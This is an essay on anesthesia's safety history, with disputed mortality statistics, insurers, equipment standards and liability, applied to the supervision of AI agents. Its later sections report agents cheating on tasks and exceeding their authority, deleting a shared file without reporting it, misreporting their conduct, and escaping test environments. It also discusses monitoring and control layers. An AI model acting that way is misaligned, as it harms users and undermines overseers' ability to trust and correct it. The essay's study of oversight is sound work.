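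Specialists at the time weren't sure whether anesthesia deaths had fallen, or when. Gerald Zeitlin compared death rates from two periods in Massachusetts. From 1955 to 1964, a private practice recorded 15 anesthetic deaths in 69,291 anesthetics, or 2.16 per 10,000. For 1977 to 1984, Zeitlin divided 31 malpractice claims for deaths by an estimated 1.92 million anesthetics, assuming that each insured anesthesiologist gave 800 a year. The result was 0.16 per 10,000, an apparent 13-fold improvement.

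In a 1990 review for APSF, Keenan pointed out that malpractice claims are not the same as deaths, and that estimating a denominator "cannot substitute for counting" it. Studies from Finland, Canada and France still found one or two deaths per 10,000 in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Keenan thought the rate had probably fallen since then, but saw no firm proof. Zeitlin replied that a British inquiry and the Harvard data had both produced a rate of only 0.05 per 10,000. That rate covered only deaths due solely to anesthesia, so the two men disagreed partly because they were counting different deaths.

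### Lagasse's challenge to the Institute of Medicine

Lagasse looked for the basis of the Institute's figures, but the Institute's reference did not identify the underlying studies. He found 23 anesthesia-related mortality rates in the research literature, ranging from 1 in 1,388 to 1 in 85,708. The only figure near 1 in 200,000 came from Eichhorn's 1989 study of the Harvard hospitals, which counted deaths much more narrowly. It included only deaths during surgery, among fairly healthy patients, that were due solely to anesthesia and that the hospitals had reported to their insurer.

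Lagasse suspected that the Institute had compared an old rate for deaths to which anesthesia contributed at all with a new rate for deaths caused by anesthesia alone. His own data show how easily that could happen. When he counted only fairly healthy patients whose deaths led to legal action, the rate was 1 in 126,711, roughly consistent with Eichhorn's figure. His broader rate was about ten times as high.

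He then plotted the published rates on a control chart, a tool from factory quality control for telling a real change from ordinary variation. Under one of the chart's rules, seven successive rises or falls count as a trend, and the rates showed no such run. He concluded that the evidence did not support the reported decline, though he credited the specialty with many advances in safety.

This is a convincing case against the Institute's numbers, but a weaker case that deaths didn't fall at all. Most points on the chart were more than three standard deviations from the average, so the studies differed far more than chance would explain. Scatter that wide could hide a real fall. Lagasse also left the earliest large studies off the chart because his database search began in 1966, and he accepted that they suggested an improvement. His challenge therefore applies mainly to the decades of the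 reforms.

Cooper and Gaba answered him in the same volume of *Anesthesiology* with an editorial whose title began "No myth" and called anesthesia "a model for addressing patient safety". The word "addressing" makes their claim easier to defend than the Institute's, because a specialty can be a good example of how to study and fix hazards even if nobody knows how many deaths it prevented. But readers in other fields still need to know how many deaths were prevented if they want to know what to expect from copying it.

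Later studies have not settled the matter. A French survey estimated that anesthesia-related mortality in 1999 was a tenth of the rate in 1978 to 1982. Lagasse (2006), in *To See or Not to See*, objected that the new survey had used different methods from the old one. The new survey screened death certificates before any anesthesiologist saw a case and excluded deaths that the patient's medical history explained. Those patients were often very sick and having risky operations, and Lagasse thought their deaths were the most likely to involve an anesthetist's error.

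*Perioperative and anesthesia-related cardiac arrest and mortality rates in Brazil*, a 2020 meta-analysis, found 1.75 anesthesia-related deaths per 10,000 before 1990 and 0.67 afterwards, but the estimates were so uncertain that chance could easily explain the difference. *Perioperative and Anesthesia-Related Mortality* notes that most studies since about 2000 have reported fewer than one death per 10,000, a half to a third of the rate in studies from the 1980s. A twofold or threefold fall since the 1980s seems the most reasonable estimate. It matches the pooled figures for deaths due partly to anesthesia and is far smaller than a 40-fold fall.

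Reported complication rates in a newer US registry fell by more than half in four years, according to Newswise's *Huge registry shows anesthesia complication rates dropped by more than half*. The registry held data from about a quarter of US anesthesia practices, and it measured complications rather than deaths. The rate in a registry that is still recruiting can also fall because safer practices join, even if no practice improves.

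### What else could have reduced deaths

Bainbridge and colleagues list many possible causes besides safety reforms. Anesthetists got better drugs, techniques and training. Surgeons chose patients more carefully and became better at preventing infection, and hospitals improved blood transfusion and intensive care. The pooled studies contained too little detail to separate these effects. Bainbridge also told Western News, his university's newspaper, that he credited better operating-room equipment, more precise treatment of patients' diseases, surgical checklists and strong hospital infrastructure. Only some of these are among anesthesia's famous reforms.

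A rough test of whether the reforms helped is to compare anesthetic deaths with all deaths around the time of surgery. Better antibiotics or intensive care should reduce both, while safer anesthesia should reduce anesthetic deaths by a larger proportion. Between the 1970s–80s and the 1990s–2000s, deaths from all causes in more developed countries fell by 45%. Deaths due partly to anesthesia fell by 64%, which suggests the reforms helped. But deaths due solely to anesthesia fell by only 22%, which could be due to chance. Connectors and disconnection alarms should affect these deaths most directly.

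The test is crude because the three rates come from different studies. Reviewers' standards also change. Keats complained in 1979 that committees could blame only the causes they knew about, and a committee in 2000 may have attributed a death to heart disease that earlier committees would have attributed to the anesthetic. The reforms probably prevented some deaths, because they addressed known causes of death and the wider count fell, but nobody can say what share of the fall they account for.

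### How much could equipment and displays explain?

Eichhorn's Harvard study bears most directly on the equipment, because eight of its 11 severe accidents were preventable failures to ventilate the patient or deliver enough oxygen. The required alarms and closer monitoring could catch such failures. The drop in accidents after the standards took effect could still be luck, since chance alone would produce so few accidents about one time in five.

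Eichhorn's death rate of 1 in 200,200 also limits how many lives the standards could have saved. It amounts to about five deaths in the million or so anesthetics he studied, so preventing every such death would have saved about five fairly healthy patients per million. The pooled rate of deaths due solely to anesthesia had fallen by more than 300 per million since the 1950s and 1960s, so the standards can't have caused most of that fall. The standards may have saved more lives among sicker patients, whom the study left out, and the insurer may not have heard about every accident.

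Malpractice claims suggest a similar limit for breathing circuits and gas controls. Even in the 1970s, perfect gas delivery equipment would have prevented at most one in 25 general-anesthesia claims, although the claims involving that equipment were unusually severe.

The claims offer less support for monitors. Frederick Cheney and colleagues examined 6,894 claims and found that the share involving death or brain damage fell between 1975 and 2000, but they could not connect the fall to the spread of pulse oximeters and capnographs. Lagasse warned in *To See or Not to See* that such data can't prove a monitor useless either. In a study he had coauthored, anesthetists' errors injured 13 patients, none of whom sued, while 18 legal actions concerned cases in which reviewers found no error. The Danish trial of oximetry was a much fairer test, but it was too small to show whether oximetry prevents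 rare disasters.

So it is plausible that equipment and displays caused much of the fall in deaths from one kind of accident, the sudden loss of oxygen or ventilation in a patient who should have survived. The evidence doesn't support that claim for anesthetic deaths in general.

### What to measure when an agent's interface changes

Companies that redesign how they supervise AI agents are about to repeat this history. They have no agreed definition of a harmful session, and when Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode, it divided harmful sessions by flagged sessions instead of all sessions. A company needs to choose its definitions before the redesign, while nobody knows which ones will make the results look good.

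Lagasse's table suggests reporting several counts side by side:

| Sessions to count | Closest anesthetic count | What the count is for |
|---|---|---|
| Any lasting harm, such as lost data, a leaked password or an outage | All deaths | Needs the least judgment, so it is the hardest to manipulate |
| Harm from an action that exceeded the agent's authority | Deaths due partly to anesthesia | Separates the agent's mistakes from harm the user asked for |
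| Harm that the supervisor approved or had a chance to stop | Deaths involving the anesthetist's error | Shows whether supervision is failing |
| Harm to which a prompt, display or control contributed | None in Lagasse's data | Shows what the redesign could have prevented |

All the counts need the same time limit. Most of the studies that Bainbridge's group pooled covered only the first day or two after surgery. A stolen password may cause damage weeks later, so 30 days would be a better limit for agents, provided the old and new interfaces are both tracked for the full 30 days.

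The denominator can change a result just as much. Suppose a company's agents cause 20 harms in 10,000 sessions, with 50 actions and 20 prompts in each session. After a redesign, the agents again cause 20 harms in 10,000 sessions, but each session now has 100 actions and five prompts. Harm per session hasn't changed, harm per action has halved, and harm per prompt has quadrupled. All three rates are correct, but harm per completed task is the nearest equivalent of deaths per anesthetic, because the completed task is what the user wanted. The company should also record the other three rates, since agents' sessions are getting longer.

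Anesthesiologists grade how sick each patient is before surgery, and agents' tasks need similar grades. For example, agents might run 90,000 sessions on isolated copies, with nine harms, and 10,000 on live systems, with 20 harms. A new interface then halves the rate of harm for both kinds of task, and supervisors start trusting agents with more live work. There are now 60,000 sessions on copies, with three harms, and 40,000 on live systems, with 40. Total harms have risen from 29 to 43 because more of the work is live, and a manager who saw only the totals would scrap a good design. Someone has to grade each task before it starts, because anyone who already knows the outcome will tend to call a disastrous task risky.

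Reviewers who judge whether the interface contributed should not know which version the supervisor was using. Lagasse also recommends recording the circumstances of each death along with the committee's verdict, so later reviewers can judge the case by their own standards. For agents, this means keeping the session log and a record of what was on the screen.

The biggest weakness in the anesthesia evidence is that many things changed at once. A company can avoid this by randomly assigning users to the old or new interface during the same weeks, with the same model. New models arrive every few months, faster than new drugs reached anesthetists, so a comparison of this year with last year will mostly measure the change in model. The company should also keep users who switch the checks off in their assigned group, because a design that people abandon isn't protecting them, and dropping their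 sessions would hide that failure.

Serious harm is so rare that a trial must be very large to show whether a redesign reduced it. A trial needs about 46 harmful events under the old design to have an 80% chance of detecting that the new one halved serious harm. At Lagasse's rate of 1 in 13,177, each group would need about 600,000 anesthetics, more than three times as many as his hospitals gave in eight years. If agents cause serious harm once in 10,000 tasks, each group would need about 460,000 tasks. A large AI developer could run that trial in weeks, but most of its customers couldn't.

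Smaller companies could pool their data or start from the harmful sessions and work backward. *Impact of Anesthesia Management Characteristics*, a letter about a Dutch study, describes how researchers worked backward from anesthetic deaths. They compared the care of 807 patients who had died or fallen into a coma within 24 hours of surgery with that of 883 others. This design needs far fewer cases, but the comparison group must resemble the harmed group. The Dutch researchers matched patients only on age and sex and had to adjust for other differences statistically. An agent study would need to match at least the model, the kind of task and the agent's access.

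A company can learn faster from planted commands and near misses because they are more common than actual data losses. It could reasonably use them to choose between two prompts, but they can't establish that fewer people will lose their data.

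## Who had to fix the equipment, and who must fix agent interfaces

An anesthetist who kept bumping an oxygen knob could report it but couldn't redesign the machine. The manufacturer decided where the knob went, and the hospital decided when to replace the machine. Findings like Cooper's couldn't change either decision until somebody gave manufacturers and hospitals a reason to act. Supervisors of AI agents have the same problem, because they can't rewrite a permission prompt that doesn't show what a command will delete.

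### Insurance bills and a television program

In the early 1980s, malpractice insurance became hard for many US doctors to afford. Anesthesiologists made up 3% of insured physicians but accounted for 11% of the money paid for patient injuries (Cheney, 1999, *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project*). Their premiums were often two to three times those of other doctors (Hallinan, 2005, *Anesthesiologists Now Offer Model of How to Improve Safety, Lower Premiums*, Wall Street Journal). One Arizona anesthesiologist's premium rose from $20,000 or less to $50,000 a year.

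Then, on 22 April 1982, the ABC program *20/20* broadcast "The Deep Sleep", a report warning that 6,000 people would die or suffer brain damage from anesthesia that year. Pierce, in *Looking Back*, calls it a watershed. One patient in the report was in a coma because an anesthesiologist had turned off the oxygen instead of the nitrous oxide at the end of an operation. The program counted this among the mistakes of anesthesiologists. Calverley had described similar mix-ups eleven years earlier and blamed the arrangement of the controls.

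Ellison Pierce had kept notes and clippings on anesthetic accidents since 1962, when his department assigned him a lecture on the subject. By 1982 he was first vice president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists, and he used the alarm over the broadcast to get the society to create a committee on patient safety. He thought making anesthesia safer was the solution to both accidents and malpractice costs (Eichhorn, 2010, *The APSF at 25*). Many other doctors' groups were asking legislators to limit lawsuits instead.

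### A foundation with manufacturers and insurers inside it

In 1984 Pierce, Cooper and Richard Kitz, the head of Cooper's department, held an international meeting in Boston on preventable anesthetic deaths and injuries. Pierce proposed an independent foundation on the subject to a few people who stayed behind afterwards. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation began work in 1985. Because it was independent of the specialty society, it could talk openly about accidents and bring in people who were not anesthesiologists.

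The society contributed $100,000. Ohmeda, which made anesthetic machines, matched that sum, as did a charitable foundation that had grown out of another equipment company, Puritan Bennett. The first seven-member executive committee included the head of Harvard's malpractice insurer and the chief executives of both equipment companies, who could order a control redesigned when they heard it was dangerous.

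This arrangement had a conflict of interest, since manufacturers profit when hospitals buy safety equipment. Hallinan reports early worries that the foundation existed to sell machines. Pierce told him that these faded as company money paid for important research. But the worries were reasonable, because the foundation campaigned for every anesthetist to use a pulse oximeter, and the large Danish trial later found no clear effect on complications or deaths.

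The foundation mailed the first issue of its newsletter to 45,000 people in March 1986 and awarded small research grants, including one for Gaba's early work with simulators. Keats, who had accused the old review committees of finding error because they looked for nothing else, ran the committee that judged the grant applications. APSF (2000) attributes the foundation's success to this mix of education and research, and says it "did not have to regulate or set standards."

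That is true of the organization but understates what its members did elsewhere. Eichhorn (2025), in *40 Years of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation*, notes that he edited the newsletter while serving as secretary of the specialty society's standards committee, and had already chaired the group that developed Harvard's standards. Pierce had started the society's committee during his presidency. The foundation could leave the rules to other organizations partly because its own members were helping to write them there.

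### Opening the insurers' files

In 1984 nobody had a national picture of how anesthetics injured patients. Insurers had much of the information in their files on closed malpractice claims. These typically held the hospital's records, statements from the staff, experts' opinions and the cost of the settlement or award. Most insurers at first hesitated to share the files, citing patients' privacy. St. Paul Fire and Marine agreed because it was losing heavily on anesthesia claims, and others followed.

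Practicing anesthesiologists volunteered to spend days at the insurers' offices, filling in a standard form for each claim. The database did not identify any doctor, patient or hospital. Among the first 900 claims, the researchers found 14 young, healthy patients whose hearts suddenly stopped under spinal anesthesia. Six died and the other eight suffered permanent brain damage, although staff had managed each emergency appropriately by the standards of the time. A single hospital would probably never have seen enough of these cases to notice a pattern. The researchers recommended giving epinephrine, a drug that stimulates the heart, much earlier in such emergencies.

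The files also showed how often breathing problems led to death or brain damage. The society's standards committee considered this evidence when it made pulse oximetry compulsory. Cheney doesn't claim the standards depended on it, but says there was no other substantial national evidence. By 1999 the participating insurers covered about 14,500 of roughly 23,000 practicing anesthesiologists. The method is slow because a claim usually takes about five years to close and enter the database.

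### New standards and old machines

The United States had a safety standard for anesthetic machines by 1979, three years before the broadcast and six before the foundation was established. Publicity and the foundation therefore can't explain how the standard began, though they may have contributed to later versions. APSF's *Anesthesia Machine Standards Enhance Safety* describes a committee rewriting it. According to APSF's *Old Anesthesia Equipment Target of Study, Panel; ASA Policy Recommended*, a new version appeared in 1988, and a speaker told the specialty's panel that every machine bought in 1989 should meet it.

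A design standard does little for a hospital that keeps its old machines. In a 1986 article republished by APSF, Pierce cited estimates that an anesthetic machine was safe for about ten years, and said cost was a major obstacle to replacing equipment, perhaps the main one. An oximeter and a capnograph together cost about $10,000 in the 1980s, and he later recalled how hard it was to get hospitals to buy them. But he also cited an estimate that the recommended monitors and alarms cost only about $7 per patient over their useful life.

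An attorney experienced in defending manufacturers advised the same panel to stop calling old machines "obsolete", presumably because he expected injured patients' lawyers to quote the word.

Manufacturers also had a commercial reason to accept common rules. APSF's *European “Workstation” Rules Will Influence U.S. Anesthesia Machines* explains that a machine certified to a planned international standard could be sold throughout the European Economic Community without separate tests for a dozen or more countries.

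Pierce wanted insurers to push hospitals too. He proposed lower premiums for departments with good monitoring and safety programs, and possible surcharges for those with repeated accidents. He also wrote that some departments would develop adequate standards "only by regulation." He evidently expected persuasion to fail at some hospitals, although the organization he founded was later proud of not regulating.

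### Who gets the credit?

By 1990 the claims researchers were running short of new files. In *Far Fewer Closed Claims Available; Director of Study Calls for Help*, Cheney (1990) appealed for more because his usual sources hadn't collected enough to justify a visit. He called this "a good problem to have". APSF (2001) reported fewer payments to patients, and smaller ones after inflation. In 2005, according to Hallinan, the average premium was under $21,000, which was less than anesthesiologists had paid twenty years earlier, after inflation.

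Falling premiums suggest fewer serious injuries but can't prove it, because premiums also depend on how many people sue and how much courts award. The drop matters here because safer practice came with a financial reward, which no committee had been able to offer.

Gaba (2000), in *Anaesthesiology as a model for patient safety in health care*, credits staff interested in technology, the malpractice crisis and, "perhaps most crucially", leaders willing to admit that patients were not safe enough. *The Evolution of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Movement in America* (2021) credits a small team whose members served on several of the new bodies at once and could coordinate them.

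*Tribute to Dr. Takuo Aoyagi, inventor of pulse oximetry* gives more weight to the instruments. A Japanese engineer invented the oximeter, but the paper argues that Japanese companies fell behind because they didn't appreciate the need to work with its users. A law text from LSU credits better technology and tighter standards, but also "the elimination of many marginal practitioners". The foundation would have disliked that explanation, since in 2000 it objected to a proposal for identifying and acting against "unsafe providers".

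Several of these accounts come from people with a stake in the answer, since people who lead a campaign tend to think that leadership mattered. Gaba was the foundation's secretary when he wrote his, and Eichhorn had been closely involved in the events.

Surgeons and obstetricians also had insurance crises, but many medical organizations responded by campaigning for caps on damages. High premiums alone therefore didn't produce safety reform, which gives some support to Gaba's emphasis on leaders. But anesthesia's problem was also easier in one respect, because many of its worst accidents began with a loss of oxygen or breathing, which an instrument could detect. Obstetricians had no equally simple target. Most likely, the insurance bills and the broadcast created urgency, while Cooper's research and the claims gave Pierce's group something specific to fix.

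### The person who takes the blame

The law text also says that anesthesiologists bore full responsibility for injuries but had limited authority over the patient's care. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish describes the extreme form of this position, in which people take the blame for a system they could barely control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, a person in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its designer's reputation.

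The anesthetists with the faulty drug pump were in that position. They pressed OFF, but the drug kept flowing, and the manufacturer blamed the operator. The anesthesiologist who left a paralyzed patient to talk to a film crew was not in that position, because he could have stayed.

Passi and Singh fear that supervisors of AI agents are becoming moral crumple zones. In their July 2026 study for the research institute Data & Society, they quote OpenAI's assurance to users of ChatGPT's agent mode that "you're always in control." They ask what would have to be true for a user to be in control.

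Part of the answer comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists were testing whether agents, including Claude Code and Codex, could do ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly's data to represent them all.

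That fly happened to move at nearly the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent would have passed. The team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing the agent's steps. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With a different fly, the same shortcut could have given a wrong answer.

Passi and Singh conclude that to oversee an agent effectively, supervisors must know enough about what it can and can't do, see enough of its actions, have meaningful control over its behavior, and be able to intervene in time. Timely intervention depends on the other three. The products they observed mostly offered ways to intervene, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

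They divide the work of meeting these conditions between builders, who develop the agents, and deployers, the organizations that use them. Builders should let a user click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, explain what each control does, and show information suited to the task and the user's expertise. Deployers should insist on access to logs after an incident and on the right to an independent review. They should also give supervisors time, training and the authority to halt an agent, and set up reviews above the level of the individual user.

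The fieldwork is good evidence that experts can miss a failure if they check only the result. It is weaker evidence for the recommendations, which nobody in the study tried out. The laboratory team was also looking for agents' mistakes and usually examined finished runs instead of supervising live work, so someone with a deadline would probably catch fewer mistakes.

### Who can force a redesign now

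Developers could act fastest, because they can change a permission prompt for every user with one software update, while a hospital might keep an anesthetic machine for ten years. The difficulty is motivation, since, as Passi and Singh observe, the market often favors agents that finish tasks smoothly, while oversight needs some deliberate interruptions.

Employers can refuse to buy an agent product, as hospitals could refuse to buy an anesthesia machine. A large customer can demand complete logs or reject a product whose stop button leaves remote jobs running. A small business has little influence over a developer, much as a single hospital had little over Ohmeda. It would do better to buy through a group or adopt a shared standard.

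Insurers could repeat what St. Paul did. An insurer that covers losses caused by agents could require each claim to include the session log and a record of what the supervisor saw, then let researchers study the anonymized files. It could also charge less to companies that limit their agents' access. But the insurer would still put direct pressure only on the company that bought the policy. Anesthesia's insurers faced the same limit, since they charged doctors and hospitals for accidents that a manufacturer's design might have helped cause. The foundation helped by bringing insurers and manufacturers together.

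The effect could extend to training as well as equipment. PSQH's *Letter To The Editor* says Harvard's anesthesia chiefs asked their malpractice insurer for an incentive to get every anesthesiologist to take a one-day simulator course. The letter calls the program a great success and says malpractice costs kept falling, though they were already falling before it began.

Courts can make a developer pay after an accident, which gives it a reason to prevent the next one. The European Union's new product liability directive explicitly treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person won't have to prove that the developer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. But companies can't claim under the directive, and it doesn't cover the loss of data used for professional purposes. A business whose agent deletes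 its customer database would have to rely on other law or on its contract with the developer, which may limit its compensation.

### What European and US rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to an equipment standard for oversight interfaces. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Its requirements resemble the four conditions in the Data & Society study.

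| Condition | What Article 14 requires the design to allow | What that could mean for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Understanding the system's abilities and limits, and staying aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | A clear notice of which actions the automated check doesn't review |
| Observation | Monitoring the system, noticing anomalies and interpreting its output correctly | A display that flags "All tests pass" when no tests ran |
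| Control | Deciding not to use the system, or disregarding, overriding or reversing its output | A way to reject one change without losing the rest |
| Intervention | Interrupting the system with a stop button or similar procedure so that it halts in a safe state | A stop button that also ends remote jobs and lists unfinished work |

The law divides responsibility much as Passi and Singh do. Providers must build in oversight measures where technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

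These duties don't apply yet. EU lawmakers postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as hiring, education and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The duties also cover only high-risk systems. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but a programming agent with access to a customer database normally would not. Article 14 would therefore not have required a better prompt for Grigorev.

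The European Commission already has powers over general-purpose AI models and can fine their providers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Those cases concern containment during testing, so even a severe penalty might not change what an ordinary supervisor sees.

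The US commitments are voluntary. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The White House announced deadlines on 3 December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

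None of these deadlines concerns the design of an oversight interface. The standards due in January could require auditors to examine one, for example by pressing the stop button at random and checking what keeps running. If the standards cover only a company's internal procedures, a developer could pass its audit and still ship a prompt that shows a script's name but not what the script deletes.

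### When the user switched the checks off

There is a serious case for holding users responsible if they bypass an agent's checks. They chose to do so, usually after a warning, and they know far better than the developer what is on their computer. Users who expect to be held responsible for a disaster have a reason to keep the checks on. If developers were responsible instead, they might remove the option to bypass checks for everyone, including experts who use it safely on disposable copies. Grigorev, who had turned off permission prompts, said the loss of his database was his own fault.

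This argument is convincing when the user is an expert working on their own project. It is weaker when the user is an employee whose manager expects results that are possible only with the checks off. That employee may know the risk but lack the authority to refuse the deadline, so the employer should answer for the choice. Customers who lose their data had no say in it, and they need someone to compensate them regardless of who turned the checks off.

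Telling users to give better instructions has limits too. Users can't foresee every mistake, which is partly why the checks are needed. The laboratory team debated how much scientific method to put into its prompts, because the agent had to guess if they wrote too little, and they had done the thinking for it if they wrote too much. In one small experiment, the detailed prompt also cost more to run.

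Developers can also predict that people will use the bypass, since a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started in that mode. For high-risk systems, Article 14 covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as intended use, and it would be hard to call the use of a setting the product offers unforeseeable. A user can owe compensation for one deleted database, but the developer is still responsible for a design that makes such deletions common. Only the developer can make the bypass expire after an hour or confine it to an isolated copy, just as only a manufacturer could build the timed pause button that researchers wanted on ventilators.

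## Where the comparison between patients and AI agents breaks down

A timed pause button makes sense for agents only if supervising an agent resembles supervising a patient on a ventilator. Anesthesia's methods made people better at supervising patients, though with less proof than their reputation suggests, so by analogy they should help people supervise agents too. The analogy holds only if the two jobs are similar in the respects that made the methods work. An agent's lack of a pulse doesn't matter, because a pulse was useful only as reliable evidence of how the patient was doing.

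Five features of anesthesia seem to have mattered most to the success of its safety reforms. A patient's body has no aims that compete with the anesthetist's. Its signals are physical and hard to fake. One trained person watches one patient, and understands the process well enough to judge it. The equipment also changes slowly, so lessons stay useful for several years. AI agents differ on all five, though not always by enough to make a method borrowed from anesthesia useless.

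### A patient's body is not trying to finish a task

Gas connectors work partly because nitrous oxide doesn't seek a way around them. A patient's body regulates itself and may react badly to a drug, but it doesn't pursue a goal by a route the anesthetist has forbidden. AI developers, however, train models to complete tasks, and the resulting agents sometimes break the user's rules to do so.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this cheating in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which defines the term as going outside a task's scope or rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. The term does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive. AISI gave five models hacking exercises with set limits, and all five cheated, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The more capable models did not consistently cheat more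 or less than the others, and AISI suspects that much depends on how each developer trained its model.

Later tests found very large differences between models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

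The individual rates are imprecise (the 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%), but chance can't explain a nearly 80-fold difference between the best and worst models. An anesthetist has to take whichever patient needs the operation, while a company can choose its model, and that choice may prevent more trouble than a better permission prompt.

Telling an agent not to cheat helps, but not reliably. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate was 33.0% when the instructions didn't mention cheating. It fell to 8.5% when they listed the forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, although four models cheated more.

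Stated limits worked much better for Yang and colleagues, probably because their agents had mostly gone too far for lack of information and could do the job within the limits once they had it. Kouremetis's models often couldn't do their tasks within the limits. When given no warning, they passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. So a stated limit seems to work well when the agent has misunderstood what is allowed, and less well when the limit keeps it from reaching its goal.

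According to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorized actions online and showed signs of deception during a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026. The institute's remedies, listed in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), would be familiar to an anesthetist: new controls on when agents can reach the internet, and real-time monitoring that should detect and block malicious agents.

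Engineered safeguards and monitors therefore remain useful for overseeing an agent that has aims, but they have to meet a higher standard. A gas connector has to stop a tired person from attaching the wrong hose, while a limit on an agent's access has to work even though the agent may try one way after another to get around it. Specialists in computer security should therefore test these limits, as well as specialists in human factors.

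### A blood-oxygen reading has no author

Physical signals are often wrong, as when an oximeter slips off a finger or a pipe labeled "oxygen" carries nitrous oxide. But nobody chooses what an instrument shows, and the anesthetist can check it against another that works on a different principle. A capnograph and an oximeter, for example, are unlikely to both fail in ways that hide the same problem.

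Much of a supervisor's evidence about an agent is text that the agent wrote. Agreement among its plan, running commentary and final message therefore proves little. The 1987 accident analysis in APSF's newsletter, citing the Three Mile Island nuclear accident as an example, warned that operators accept readings that fit their mental map of the situation and may reject abnormal ones even when they are true. An agent's supervisor often gets that map from the agent.

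Asking an agent what it did is not a dependable check. When AISI asked its models about their conduct, they did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some of this may be misunderstanding, since the models often described a forbidden action as allowed. The reasoning the models wrote as they worked was also unreliable evidence. It often didn't mention the cheating, and in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. Investigators should check both the agent's answers and its written reasoning against the log of its actions.

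In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collected 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. Twenty-five had elements of both overreach and deception, and in five the agent's actions could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

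That is good news, but the sample is biased toward such a result. An agent that successfully hid the evidence of its actions would be missing from the list, much as near misses were missing from the old committees' files of deaths. Nearly all the cases came from METR's own tests or from what Anthropic and OpenAI had published, and METR can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

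### One anesthetist, one patient

The ASA's standards require a qualified person to stay with each patient throughout the operation. Users of AI agents have an incentive to leave them unattended, because much of an agent's value comes from working while nobody watches, and one person can start several at once.

Their tasks are also getting longer. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have a time horizon of up to 27 hours, meaning that they succeed half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person that long. A supervisor should expect about half the results of 27-hour tasks to be failures and has to work out which ones.

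The 27-hour figure is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that applies to this figure, the true horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The estimated speed of improvement, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

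If checking a result takes a tenth as long as a person would need to do the work, a 27-hour task needs 2.7 hours of checking, and a supervisor can check about three a day. Five agents that each finish two such tasks a day would create 27 hours of checking daily. The one-tenth figure is a guess, but halving it would still leave 13.5 hours, more than a full day's work.

Much larger groups of agents already exist. Faisal reports that in July roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to stay isolated during a test, exchanged more than 70,000 messages. A person reading one message every ten seconds would need over 190 hours to read them all.

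There is little direct evidence on how many agents one person can supervise. Grunde-McLaughlin tested three tasks at once but had no single-task comparison. Older research on attention is not encouraging, since a classic study cited in Communications of the ACM found that even highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour.

Requiring a person to be present is unworkable at these numbers, so people have to divide the job of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes at least three layers. In the real-time layer, people correct individual outputs before they do harm. In the systemic layer, developers look for patterns across many tasks and redesign or retrain the system. In a third layer, compliance officers enforce laws and contracts. In radiology, for example, a doctor corrects an AI-written report on a patient,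 while a system designer watches for a gradual decline in the AI's accuracy.

For agents, the real-time supervisor could handle only the few actions that an automated check refers to them, while a colleague studies the logs of all the sessions. The framework is an untested proposal, and Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight may not be humanly possible in some settings. A company can find the limit of what its supervisors can oversee by planting harmless faults and adding agents until the supervisors begin to miss the faults.

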